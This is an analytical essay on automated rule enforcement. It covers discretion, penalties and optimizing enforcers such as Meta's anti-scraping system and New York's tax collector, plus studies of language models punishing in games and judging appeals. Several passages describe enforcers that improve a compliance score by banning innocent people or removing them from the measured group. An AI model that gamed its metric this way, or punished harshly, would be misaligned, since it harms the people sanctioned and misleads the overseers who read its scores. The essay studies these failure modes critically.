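Officers help keep penalties proportionate when they let a driver off with a warning because the road was empty, the driver was rushing someone to hospital, or the speed limit sign had fallen down. A program can take account of such facts only if its designers anticipated them and it has the data to recognize them.

Discretion also lets governments keep rules that they don't fully intend to enforce. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", since the strict wording satisfies the activists who wanted it. His favourite example is a Maryland highway with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where driving that slowly would risk a rear-end collision. A strict automated enforcer would hold drivers to a limit that almost nobody, perhaps not even the officials who set it, expects them to obey.

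Leniency is harder to sustain once a machine has recorded the violation. An officer who ignores a speeding car leaves no record, but an agency whose software logs the car has a record of a violation it chose not to punish, and may feel pressure to act on every violation it records. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether perfect detection creates a duty of perfect enforcement. They also worry about civil disobedience, because people sometimes change unjust laws by breaking them, and they can't do that if breaking them is impossible.

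They propose a principle of conservation, under which an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgment and delay in another. For instance, if cameras detect violations, people should review what the cameras flag, and if software also decides the cases, people should hear the appeals.

Human review may be a formality, though, since nobody could carefully review 500 tickets from one commute. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, warns that human review is not always meaningful, and Hartzog and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people follow a computer's recommendation even when they suspect a malfunction.

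Delay and inefficiency are also poor substitutes for judgment. If slow procedures brought the chance of a sanction in the earlier example back to 1 percent, the average penalty would return to $10. But one violator in a hundred would still pay $1,000, selected by bad luck rather than by blame. Keeping the good detection and cutting the fine would be simpler.

Software could also exercise some discretion itself. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat a rule as the stored result of an agreement that people reached, or would have reached, about a class of cases. Applying the rule takes little effort but sometimes gives a bad answer. They propose that an AI system choose case by case between following the rule and simulating what the affected people would agree to, depending on whether the better answer is worth the extra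 effort.

In one version of the proposal, the system scores an outcome by multiplying each party's gain compared with having no agreement, then subtracting a penalty for the effort of working out the answer. Multiplying the gains gives individuals a protection that a compliance objective lacks, because an outcome that leaves one person with no gain scores zero before the subtraction, however much everyone else benefits.

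Suppose a claimant misses the benefits office's ten-day deadline by a day because of an emergency operation. A strict system would impose the sanction. The kind of system Levine and colleagues describe might infer that taxpayers and claimants would both accept an exception, since any of them could end up in hospital. It would still apply the deadline mechanically to ordinary cases. But claimants would find it harder to predict what the system will do, and the office would have to trust the system's model of what people would accept.

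### Describing facts and judging violations

A strict enforcer can also find more violations than people would, even given the same evidence. A natural way to build one is to train a model to recognize the facts a rule mentions and then apply the rule as a matter of logic. If the dress code bans short skirts and the model detects a short skirt, it reports a violation.

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether this reproduces human judgment. They wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts. For each item, twenty people said which features were present without seeing the code, and another twenty saw the code and said whether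 the item broke it.

The two methods should give the same answer, but the descriptions from people who only described the facts yielded more violations. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It persisted when the researchers told the people describing the facts the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

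Part of the gap could in principle arise because a single feature is enough for a violation. If people wrongly report each of three features 5 percent of the time, independently, they will wrongly report at least one about 14 percent of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to say the feature was present.

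Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging someone give that person the benefit of the doubt. Suppose *F* is the harm from wrongly finding a violation and *M* is the harm from missing one. Someone who wants to minimize expected harm should find a violation only when its probability is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 80 percent if a wrongful finding is four times as harmful. This explanation fits the results, although the study didn't test it directly.

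The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and compared their predictions with people's direct judgments on new items. In all four settings, the models trained on factual descriptions wrongly reported violations more often. Using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

A defender of strict rules could argue that the people describing the facts were right and the others were too lenient. The study can't show which group was right, because whether a skirt is "short" has no objectively correct answer. But the groups generally disagreed most about borderline items, where a fixed penalty is hardest to defend. The participants were also online workers judging invented codes, and nobody suffered if they found a violation. People deciding whether to cut off a real family's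 benefits might be even more lenient, or they might become hardened to it.

The models in the study are old, and they learned each code from a few thousand labelled examples. An enforcer built on a current language model could read the rule directly, so it might not have this problem. But a formalistic reading of the rule could produce the same gap even without faulty labels. An agency could check by asking the model, in separate runs, which prohibited features a case contains and whether the case breaks the rule. If the first question led to many more violations, the agency would know that its choice of question was making enforcement harsher.

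The way an agency scores rule-following can have a similar effect. If its auditors look only for violations that the system missed, the system can improve its score by finding violations in every doubtful case. The score would no longer measure whether the system applies the rule correctly, even if the agency still describes it that way.

### The case for strictness

Discretion can also harm people, because an officer who is free to waive penalties can favor friends, or let off drivers of one race more often than another. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce such bias and hold people to a more consistent standard. Clear rules that always apply are also easier to plan around than rules that depend on an official's mood.

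Lax enforcement also harms people who never appear in the agency's files. Morse points out that other taxpayers pay more when some evade tax, and that people near an illegal polluter breathe worse air. Automated detection can reduce such harms. *Speeding into the Future* cites a study of Montgomery County, Maryland, in which drivers were 62 percent less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour on roads with speed cameras. Washington, D.C., issued more than 580,000 speeding tickets by camera in 2013, while its police officers issued about 80,000.

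These are good arguments for detecting violations reliably and treating similar ones alike, but neither requires heavy penalties. Fining every late form $11 is as consistent as fining every late form $1,000, and it leaves no more room for favouritism. The results from Fresno support this, since most of the improvement came with the meters and very little depended on the size of the fine.

Legislators can also write some of the officers' leniency into the rule. They could require a warning for a first lapse, count a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence, allow a margin for hills and inaccurate sensors, and reserve the heavier fines for deliberate violations. Everyone would then get the same leniency, including people who are bad at persuading an officer to let them off.

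People may treat a published margin as the new limit. In Fresno, raising the threshold from 300 gallons an hour to 500 or 700 reduced complaints but also reduced the water savings. No list of exceptions will be complete, so people with unusual excuses still need an appeal that someone will read.

Somebody also has to lower the old penalties. A system scored only on following the rule gets no credit for noticing that a $1,000 fine has become far too high, and its score would drop if it charged less. A legislature could address this in advance by making fines fall in proportion as detection rises, unless it votes otherwise. The agency would then need a good estimate of how many violations it misses, which it could get from random checks but not from its enforcement records. Once the law changed, a rule-following enforcer would apply the $11 fine as strictly as it had applied the $1,000 one.

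## What enforcers built as optimizers have done

An enforcer scored on compliance can improve its score without changing anyone's behaviour, by removing people from the group it measures. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts and 50 of them break the rules. A classifier flags 60 accounts as likely violators, of which 45 are violators and 15 are innocent. If the platform bans all 60, 935 of the remaining 940 accounts comply, or 99.5 percent. If it warns them instead and 60 percent of the flagged violators reform, 977 of the 1,000 accounts comply, or 97.7 percent. An enforcer that maximizes the compliance rate will choose the ban.

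The 15 innocent people lose their accounts and are no longer counted in the score. Warnings would score higher than the ban only if all 45 flagged violators reformed. A less accurate classifier can even raise the score. If the platform lowers its threshold and flags 49 violators along with 300 innocent accounts, banning everyone flagged leaves 651 accounts, of which 650, or 99.8 percent, comply.

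Measuring compliance as a share of the original 1,000 accounts reverses the result, because the ban leaves 93.5 percent present and compliant while the warning still leaves 97.7 percent. Counting violators makes the ban look better again, since 5 remain after the ban and 23 after the warnings. A designer could easily choose one of these measures without realizing that the choice determines who gets banned.

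### Meta's system for stopping scrapers

*Predictive Response Optimization* acknowledges that blocking every user would end all abuse. Engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, therefore designed the paper's system to minimize abuse while keeping the downsides of enforcement within set limits. They tested it on scraping, the automated copying of users' information.

For each suspicious account, the system predicts how much scraping would follow each possible response and what side effects the response would have. It then adds the predicted scraping to the weighted side effects. In the engineers' spam example, a weight of 5 would mean that blocking one legitimate post is as bad as letting through five spam posts. The system usually picks the response with the lowest predicted total, but it sometimes tries others to keep learning about responses it seldom uses. A second program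 resets the weights using the previous day's data. If the side effects of enforcement exceed the set limit, their weights go up and the system chooses milder responses.

The trials used two measures of harm: the number of days of activity lost, compared with leaving the account alone, and the number of days on which the user filed a bug report. Bug reports were counted because users often mistake a wrongful sanction for a fault in the app. The responses included doing nothing, ending one suspicious session, forcing the user to log in again and temporarily disabling the account. On Instagram, the system could also show a warning, set a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve, or text the user a code.

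The rule people had written for Instagram was much cruder. It disabled any account whose automation score passed a threshold and did nothing to the rest. Facebook's rule disabled accounts above the threshold only if they were new, had recently been recovered after a hack or had a high score for general abuse. It sent other accounts above the threshold through the recovery process.

In 2023 Meta randomly assigned flagged accounts to the old rule or the new system, with about 546,000 accounts in each Instagram group and 495,000 in each Facebook group. The table shows two-week averages. The scraping figure counts requests, weighted by how much personal information each one obtained.

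| | Instagram, old rule | Instagram, optimizer | Facebook, old rule | Facebook, optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Days active per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Days with a bug report, per 1,000 accounts | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Scraping fell by 59 percent on Instagram and 4.5 percent on Facebook. Activity rose slightly on Instagram, and the other measured side effects were small enough to be due to chance. The engineers attribute the difference between the platforms to Facebook's better starting rule and to the extra work they put into the Instagram version. Much of the Instagram gain may therefore have come from replacing a poor rule, which a person could also have done.

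The Instagram result is still evidence against the idea that optimizing an enforcer always makes it harsher. People had written the uniform, severe rule, and an optimizer that had more options and was penalized for lost activity stopped more scraping without driving users away. But the paper doesn't report how often the system disabled accounts in these trials, so it doesn't directly show that sanctions became milder.

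### What the costs left out

In June 2023 the engineers saw signs that the system was being too hard on people who used Instagram through a mobile browser. They added a separate measure of harm to users to the system, based on days active on the mobile web. From the week before the change to the week after, activity there rose 68 percent and scraping fell 12 percent. The engineers considered the problem too urgent for a controlled trial, so other changes may have contributed to these results. But the episode shows that a platform can measure harm to users and still miss harm to one group until someone looks at that group.

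The system cut back on responses once engineers assigned them a cost. When they added the cost of text messages, spending on them fell by 80 percent, with no significant change in scraping, because other responses often worked as well. When a bug trapped some users in a check that asked for a photo of their face, the system stopped using the check two days later, without any instruction from an engineer. A rule-following enforcer would have kept sending people to it until someone changed the rule.

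Neither activity nor complaints measure what a user deserves. Over a fortnight, disabling a user who logs in once loses one active day, while disabling a scraper who logs in daily loses 14. Disabling someone the system confidently predicts to be innocent has little benefit, since it prevents no scraping. But in doubtful cases, the system could respond more harshly to the same evidence when the account is rarely used. The engineers define over-enforcement as an action that turns out to have done too much harm by these measures, so a mistaken penalty may not count if the user neither leaves nor complains.

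They also describe "power users", whose legitimate activity looks automated. These users are so few that wrongly penalizing them barely affects the platform's totals. Suppose a million accounts average three active days each, and 500 power users are active on all 14 days. Disabling every power user would remove 7,000 of the three million active days, or about 0.2 percent. That loss could fit within the budget even though all of it falls on innocent people.

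### Collecting taxes in New York

In December 2009, New York State gave an optimizer stronger powers over people's money. The state's tax department can issue a levy, which orders a bank or other third party to hand over a debtor's money. State law requires it to file a warrant first, which is a formal claim against the debtor's assets. Under the old process, the department's call centre treated chronic delinquents the same way as people who had missed one payment after years of compliance. Every case began with a phone call, then moved to a warrant and a levy if the debt remained unpaid.

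*Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes the replacement system, which used about 200 facts about each taxpayer to choose the action that would bring in the most money over the long run. The system had to stay within limits on staff time and on the number of each kind of action, and to follow about 300 legal and business rules that people had written. One rule barred letters to anyone who had promised to pay within 30 days.

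Between 2009 and 2010, collections rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, while the department filed 9 percent fewer warrants and served 3 percent fewer levies. Revenue per warrant rose by 22 percent. These results led the department to reconsider its long-held assumption that more warrants and levies would bring in more money.

The comparison has no control group, and the people who made it worked for the tax department, a university, or IBM, which helped build the system. Collections normally grew by 2 to 4 percent a year, so perhaps half of the increase is due to the system. The department was also short of staff for much of 2010, which alone could have reduced the number of warrants but would not explain why revenue rose.

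The objective probably helped too, because the system was scored on money, and a phone call can produce the same payment as a levy. A levy on someone who would have paid after a call takes staff time and brings in nothing extra. If the score had been the share of taxpayers with no outstanding debt, the department could have improved it by driving indebted businesses to close, as long as closed businesses were no longer counted.

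### A simulated platform

Meta and New York changed many things at once, so their results can't show how much restraint came from the objective and how much from the limits around it. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) compared moderators on the same simulated platform, with 10,000 users over 100 time steps. Each post had a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and the moderator chose among five responses.

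| Response | Harmfulness it suits | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0–0.2 | None |
| Warning | 0.2–0.4 | User's later posts are 10% less harmful |
| Demotion | 0.4–0.6 | Post counts 75% less toward platform totals |
| Removal | 0.6–0.8 | Post disappears; user is 20% less harmful and 20% less active |
| Ban | 0.8–1.0 | Post disappears and user never posts again |

The researchers drew on studies of real platforms for these effects. They gave the platform a target for total harm, equivalent to an average of 0.3 per post, and told moderators to keep activity and engagement at the levels they would have without moderation. Two of the moderators were optimizing controllers that tried to minimize

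*L* = Σ *wⱼ* ((*sⱼ* − *rⱼ*)/*rⱼ*)² + *w*ₚ*P*.

For each of the three properties *j*, *s* is its current level, *r* its target and *w* its weight. *P* is a penalty for disproportionate responses, averaged over the interventions. It is a soft constraint, so it discourages these responses without ruling them out. The penalty is zero when a response suits the post and otherwise equals the squared distance from the post's score to the nearest end of the range suitable for that response. Banning someone for a post of 0.3 adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 before averaging, removing the post adds (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and a warning adds nothing. Ignoring a post of 0.9 adds 0.49, so the penalty also discourages leniency.

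The predictive controller estimated each response's consequences over the next 50 steps and chose the one with the lowest expected loss. The feedback controller calculated how much correction the platform needed, then chose responses whose predicted benefits added up to roughly that amount. Tessa and colleagues compared them with four simpler moderators. One did nothing, one removed every post scoring above 0.7, one always chose the response that suited the post, and one removed posts using a threshold that moved with the total level of harm. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the totals also include engagement.

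| Moderator | Harm | Activity | Disproportion | Total | Total in a surge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.000 | 0.158 | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Fixed removal | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.032 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Always proportionate | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Moving threshold | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.037 | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Predictive controller | 0.000 | 0.038 | under 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.912 |
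| Feedback controller | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Both controllers did far better than the simpler moderators. They intervened more often than fixed removal did, but mostly with mild responses. Under ordinary conditions, the predictive controller never banned anyone, and the feedback controller used bans only briefly at the start.

The predictive controller avoided bans because, with a lookahead of 50 steps, it counted enough of the activity a banned user would have contributed to make removals the better option. When the researchers cut the lookahead to one step or none, the controller no longer counted most of that activity, so bans made up a substantial share of its early responses.

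Foresight would probably have the opposite effect under a pure compliance objective. If a user posts at every step with a harmfulness of 0.9, a ban lasting 50 steps prevents 45 units of harm and blocks 50 posts. If lost posts don't count, the benefit of a ban grows with how far ahead the controller plans. The simulation didn't test this, because both controllers gave activity and engagement the same weight as harm in the main runs. The harm column gives a hint of what would happen, since four of the moderators tie at zero there and the feedback controller, which has the best total, does slightly worse.

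Lowering the weight on proportionality led both controllers to use many responses that didn't suit the post. Some were too mild, so the controllers weren't simply becoming harsher. One would expect this when activity and engagement still count, because they give the controller a reason to avoid severe responses even when proportionality matters little. At a weight of 1, the predictive controller's responses closely matched the suitable ranges, but the feedback controller's responses still strayed from them.

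In another scenario, an outside event temporarily made users more harmful. The moderator that always chose the suitable response used bans more often as more posts scored above 0.8. Each ban was proportionate according to the table of responses, but there were so many that activity largely failed to recover after the surge. The two controllers relied mainly on removals. The predictive controller treated posts of a given severity much as before, while the feedback controller moved toward stronger responses for posts above 0.6. That shift is hard to defend on a desert view, since a person could receive a heavier sanction for the same post because other people were behaving badly.

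These results come from an easier setting than any real enforcer faces. The moderators knew exactly how harmful each post was and how well each response worked on average, so they never punished a harmless post by mistake. Users also never learned to evade them.

### The ratchet

Feedback can also make sanctions keep rising. Controllers like the feedback one in the simulation typically base their correction on the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. Adding up past errors is sensible when a correction has been slightly too weak for a long time, but it can keep raising the penalty when some people can't comply however high it gets.

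Suppose the benefits office aims for no more than 50 missed reports a month, but 55 claimants miss the deadline every month because they are seriously ill or can't read the form. The enforcer adds $20 to the fine for each missed report above the target, so the fine rises by $100 a month and is $1,200 higher after a year. Everyone who could respond to a fine has already done so. The entire increase therefore falls on 55 people who can't, and their missed reports trigger the next increase. Because each adjustment is small, nobody would see a policy of $1,200 fines during the first year.

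An enforcer should bring the fine back down after a month below the target, but one that squares the errors can't, because a squared error is never negative. The feedback controller in the simulation added up squared errors, so its total could never fall.

It nevertheless used bans only briefly under ordinary conditions, probably because of how it turned the total into sanctions. When the required correction was larger than any single response could deliver, the controller picked the response with the greatest predicted benefit, counting lost activity and disproportion as harms. Accumulated error therefore could not make it choose a harsher response than the one with the best full score. If the score had measured only compliance, that response would often have been a ban.

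Penalties are more likely to ratchet upward when the target is unrealistic. When Tessa and colleagues tightened the target from an average harmfulness of 0.3 to 0.1, both controllers fell far short of their combined goals, although they did well at all the looser targets tested. An enforcer that never reaches its target always has a reason to raise penalties. Control engineers commonly prevent runaway accumulation by no longer adding up the error once the correction has reached its limit. An office could similarly stop raising a fine once an increase has failed to reduce violations.

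The ratchet is worse when a sanction itself makes compliance harder, as when a fine leads a claimant to lose the phone they use to file reports. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, found something similar in a four-player game. Players receive money from a common pool, and each decides how much to return. The returned money grows by 40 percent and goes back into the pool. Under one fixed rule, each player's share of the next payment equals their share of what the group just returned. A player who returns nothing therefore gets nothing, has nothing to return in the next round and is shut out permanently. When people played under this rule, 60 percent of games lasted all 40 rounds with at least one player still in, but none finished with all four.

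The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a program to distribute the money, scoring it on the players' total earnings. It also excluded people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then offered them a relatively generous payment to draw them back in. Players earned about 150 percent more than under the fixed rule, and the earnings were more equal. Over half of the games that lasted to the end still had all four players.

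This program had a very different objective from an enforcer that maximizes compliance. An excluded player earned nothing and couldn't help rebuild the pool, so each exclusion lowered the program's score. The program wasn't always lenient, and it was more punitive when the pool was low. Koster and colleagues show that an optimizer can find brief, reversible sanctions when its score includes the earnings of the people it sanctions. The game involved small sums and strangers online, and refusing someone a payment is milder than taking away money they already had.

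An enforcer can also move away from mild sanctions because violators learn to evade them. Meta's system initially chose a new warning screen for 13 percent of accounts, and the warning reduced scraping by 15 percent. A month later, some scrapers had learned to get past it, and the system was choosing it only 4 percent of the time. That was a sensible response to the scrapers, but an innocent user who would have seen a warning might now face something more disruptive.

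### Four remedies and how they fail

The most direct remedy is to include the harm from sanctions in the score. This works only for harms that somebody measures, and complaints are a poor measure. Meta's trials included only accounts that its classifiers had flagged with about 90 percent precision, so perhaps 100 in 1,000 were innocent. Yet the groups averaged fewer than three days with a bug report per 1,000 accounts. Some innocent users received no sanction, but many who did probably said nothing. Because reports were rare, the system also predicted them badly. On Instagram, its squared error was 13 percent larger than if it had predicted that nobody would complain.

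A better harm term in the objective would measure harm separately for groups that an average can hide, as Meta did for the mobile web. An agency could also ask a sample of sanctioned people what happened to them. The weight on harm would still be a matter of judgment. An agency that wants a better compliance figure can lower that weight without changing any written penalty, and few people outside the agency would notice.

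A hard cap on penalties is easier to check, because nobody can trade it away for compliance. But if harsher penalties always improve the score, a cap alone leaves every penalty at the maximum. One person's capped penalties can also still add up.

A cap that requires a milder step before a harsher one can change the milder step's purpose. In New York, the department could not issue a levy without a warrant. In one group of 5,255 cases, all involving people with at least one source of money that a levy could reach, the system recommended a warrant in 5,103. Miller and colleagues present this as a sign that the system planned ahead correctly, and for collecting money it did. But a warrant meant to protect debtors from sudden seizures protects them less if the system files it to make a seizure possible.

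Designers can give an enforcer a compliance target instead of telling it to maximize compliance. In the example with 1,000 accounts, both the warnings and the ban would meet a target of 97.5 percent, so even a small penalty for harm would tip the choice toward warnings. Only the ban would meet a target of 99 percent. The choice of sanction therefore depends largely on whether the person who sets the target knows what mild sanctions can achieve. If violations rise for reasons outside anyone's control, a target that was reasonable last year can lead the enforcer to make sanctions steadily harsher this year.

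People can also write the penalty schedule and leave the enforcer only to detect violations and look up the sanction, as platforms do when they escalate penalties with each strike. Optimization then can't make the sanctions harsher. But people can write poorly graded schedules, such as Instagram's rule of disabling everyone above a threshold and New York's single path from phone call to levy. Even a well-graded schedule can go wrong when conditions change, as it did in the simulated surge, which produced a mass of proportionate bans.

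A fixed rule is also easier to exploit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from experience which strategies pay. The share of firms operating just inside the legal limit was 36.7 percent when the limit was vague and 41.1 percent when it was clear and machine-readable, and consumers suffered more harm under the clear limit. A regulator that learned its own policy reduced the harm but changed the rules far more often than the others did, which would make it hard for honest firms to know what was required. A design that combined some random variation in audits with checks on actual harm did better, without more audits overall. The firms' costs and the harm they caused were invented, so the model shows that these effects can happen but not how often they do.

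These remedies fail in different ways, so an agency can combine them to cover each one's weaknesses. People could set a maximum sanction for each grade of violation and let an optimizer choose any sanction up to that limit. The optimizer's score would include harm to sanctioned people, even those who had left, and any increase in penalties would expire unless new evidence showed that it had worked. The platform with 1,000 accounts might then allow nothing heavier than a warning for a first violation. Its 15 innocent users would still receive undeserved warnings, but they would keep their accounts and remain in the count.

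## How language models punish

If a language model learned a tendency to punish heavily in training, changing the enforcer's score may not remove it. Researchers can look for this tendency by giving a model cases to decide without asking it to raise compliance.

### Punishing an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built on four language models with 1,159 people in a game. Two players have earned 30 points together, and the first divides them either evenly or in their own favour, from 16:14 up to 20:10. An observer with 10 points and no stake in the split can accept it or punish the first player. The number of points the observer must give up to punish varies from 0 to 9. Punishment cuts the first player's earnings to zero and gives nothing to the second.

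People punished more as the split became less fair, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment instead jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20:10. The price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, even punished more when punishing cost more.

The models also punished more often overall. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times those for people, and the odds for DeepSeek-R1 were about 45 times those for people. Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If people punished in half of all cases, o3-mini would punish in 92 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 98 percent.

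The study fixed the sanction, so it measures how readily models punish but not how severe a penalty they would choose. A punished player who had kept 16 points, one more than half, lost all 16. An observer could only impose this penalty or let the player off, so some of the people who accepted the 16:14 split may have done so because they thought the penalty excessive. The models were willing to impose a heavy sanction for a small wrong, but they might have chosen a two-point fine if the game had offered one.

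Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the game as a question with a correct answer, which was to punish unfairness. The models may have responded weakly to the price of punishing simply because the points were worth nothing to them. For people, each point was worth real money, though only a hundredth of a yuan. A real enforcer with a budget in its score would have more reason to weigh the cost of punishing.

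In a second experiment, asking agents to report how they felt about the split made them more likely to punish. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. Whether or not models feel anything, an office that asked its system to describe its reaction to a claimant before choosing a sanction might get harsher sanctions.

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, work through a problem before answering. They resembled people more closely than the other two models and responded more to price. But this resemblance didn't make them lenient, and DeepSeek-R1 had higher odds of punishing than GPT-3.5. The newest model in the study dates from May 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models an agency would use now.

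Each agent also received the profile of a real participant, including age, gender and scores on personality questionnaires. Agents without a profile behaved less like people. An enforcement system would normally have no profile, so the gap between models and people could be wider in practice.

### Punishing the wrong people

A model can also punish badly without being especially harsh. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. In one version, players can then pay one token to take three from someone else.

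Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15. Teo ran the game with six models from the open Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. All six contributed less when they had the option to punish, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

At three of the six sizes, the models gave more punishment to players who had contributed more. People sometimes do this too, usually because free riders want revenge for being punished. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing in the next. At two of the three sizes, the pattern also appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

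An enforcer that sanctioned the most compliant people most heavily would fail the simplest test of proportionality, which is that graver offenses receive heavier penalties. A cap on severity would limit the harm but wouldn't change who was punished most. However, the 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, so the smaller models may have failed to understand the game. Teo treats the targeting result as tentative because it changed with model size and wording. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the figures show.

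Punishment may have failed to raise cooperation more because of the players than because of the punishers. The models tended to hold their contributions steady or raise them slightly whatever happened in the game, and even well-aimed sanctions have little effect on a player who doesn't adjust.

### Who set the fine

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market experiment in which a language model chose how much to fine simulated firms. The firms, run by a small version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for competing products. The price would be about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 if the firms acted together as a monopoly. Two firms told to maximize profit averaged $1.67. The researchers then had the same model act as a "warden", which set each firm's fine after seeing its past prices and profits.

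The warden's fines were 3 to 5 percent of profits. The researchers tested the warden in markets of two and three firms, with firms that were told to maximize profit, nudged toward collusion or told outright to collude. Collusion fell in three of these six set-ups and rose in the other three, and every difference was small enough to be noise. The fines also made the market less efficient.

Fines of this size could hardly have worked. Without a warden, two firms each averaged a profit of about 27.4 a round, compared with 22.3 under full competition. The extra 5.1 is nearly a fifth of their profit, and a 4 percent fine leaves them most of it.

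On average over 300 rounds, the warden did not raise its fines to a level that would have hurt the firms. Its prompt made low prices the top priority, but also instructed it to fine the firms as little as possible and hardly affect their profits. The light fines are therefore poor evidence of a mild disposition and better evidence that an instruction to show restraint can hold a model back while its main goal goes unmet.

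A stronger model might have noticed that its fines weren't working and raised them. The small model showed signs of not being very capable. When the researchers told the firms it ran to avoid collusion, their prices went up, while the same instruction brought the prices of firms run by GPT-5.4 almost exactly to the competitive level.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used far heavier fines. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran firms that decided how much of two products to make and could collude by taking one product each. A firm that repeatedly showed signs of collusion received a warning, then successive fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of its profits for the round, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. It fell only to 44 percent when the firms' prompts banned collusion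 but there were no penalties.

The researchers set the fine at all of a firm's profits, so it is not evidence that an AI enforcer drifted toward the maximum. No language model chose a penalty, because ordinary software with fixed thresholds looked for collusion and applied the schedule of fines.

How the researchers chose the schedule is more relevant to the argument about objectives. They tried a small set of designs, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best ones on a second family of models. Dropping designs on that basis is a search guided by compliance, though people carried it out. The researchers also built in restraint by letting firms earn credits that reduced their fines and by allowing suspension only after a sustained run of violations. The suspension rule blocked 244 requests and let 12 through. Fines were still common, with 427 over 90 runs, compared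 with 303 warnings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues start from the usual deterrence condition, that the expected sanction must at least equal the gain from colluding. When detection is unreliable, meeting this condition can require heavy fines. Their main comparison used only one sanction schedule, so it doesn't show whether milder fines would have been enough. Comparing it with the warden's 4 percent doesn't show this either, because the two experiments used different games, models and detection methods.

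### Model judges

Judges normally decide cases without a compliance target, so comparing models with them is another way to look for a disposition. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. The case had four versions, which varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful and sympathetic or neither. Sympathy was not supposed to matter legally. The table gives the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the study reports.

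| | Precedent for upholding, sympathetic | Precedent for upholding, unsympathetic | Precedent for reversing, sympathetic | Precedent for reversing, unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | 80 | 72 |
| Judges | 40 | 100 | 83 | 88 |
| Students | 91 | 92 | 60 | 61 |

On average across the four versions, GPT-4o upheld 87 percent of convictions, the judges 78 percent and the students 76 percent. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first column, where the law was against a sympathetic defendant. The judges usually overturned his conviction, and GPT-4o never did. The 31 judges were split among the four versions, so their figure for each version depends on only a handful of people.

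Some of GPT-4o's apparent severity may have been deference to the lower court, since most appeals fail. In the versions where precedent favoured reversal, it disagreed with the conviction much more often when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar than when they asked it to decide the appeal as a judge.

Lawyers call GPT-4o's approach formalism, which means following the legal rule whatever one thinks of the result. Most other models took the same approach. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 of them the model was closer to the students than to the judges. The exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models they tried, was among the furthest from the judges. Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, but more to precedent.

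A second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), suggests that formalism has become stronger. It used a dispute about a car accident in which a passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the task was to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while 61 federal judges did so in 52 percent of cases. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that don't reason before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

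That figure may overstate how much the judges departed from the law. In half the versions, they had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves room for judgment. Posner and Saran also point out that judges who depart from a rule may be avoiding a bad outcome its drafters didn't foresee.

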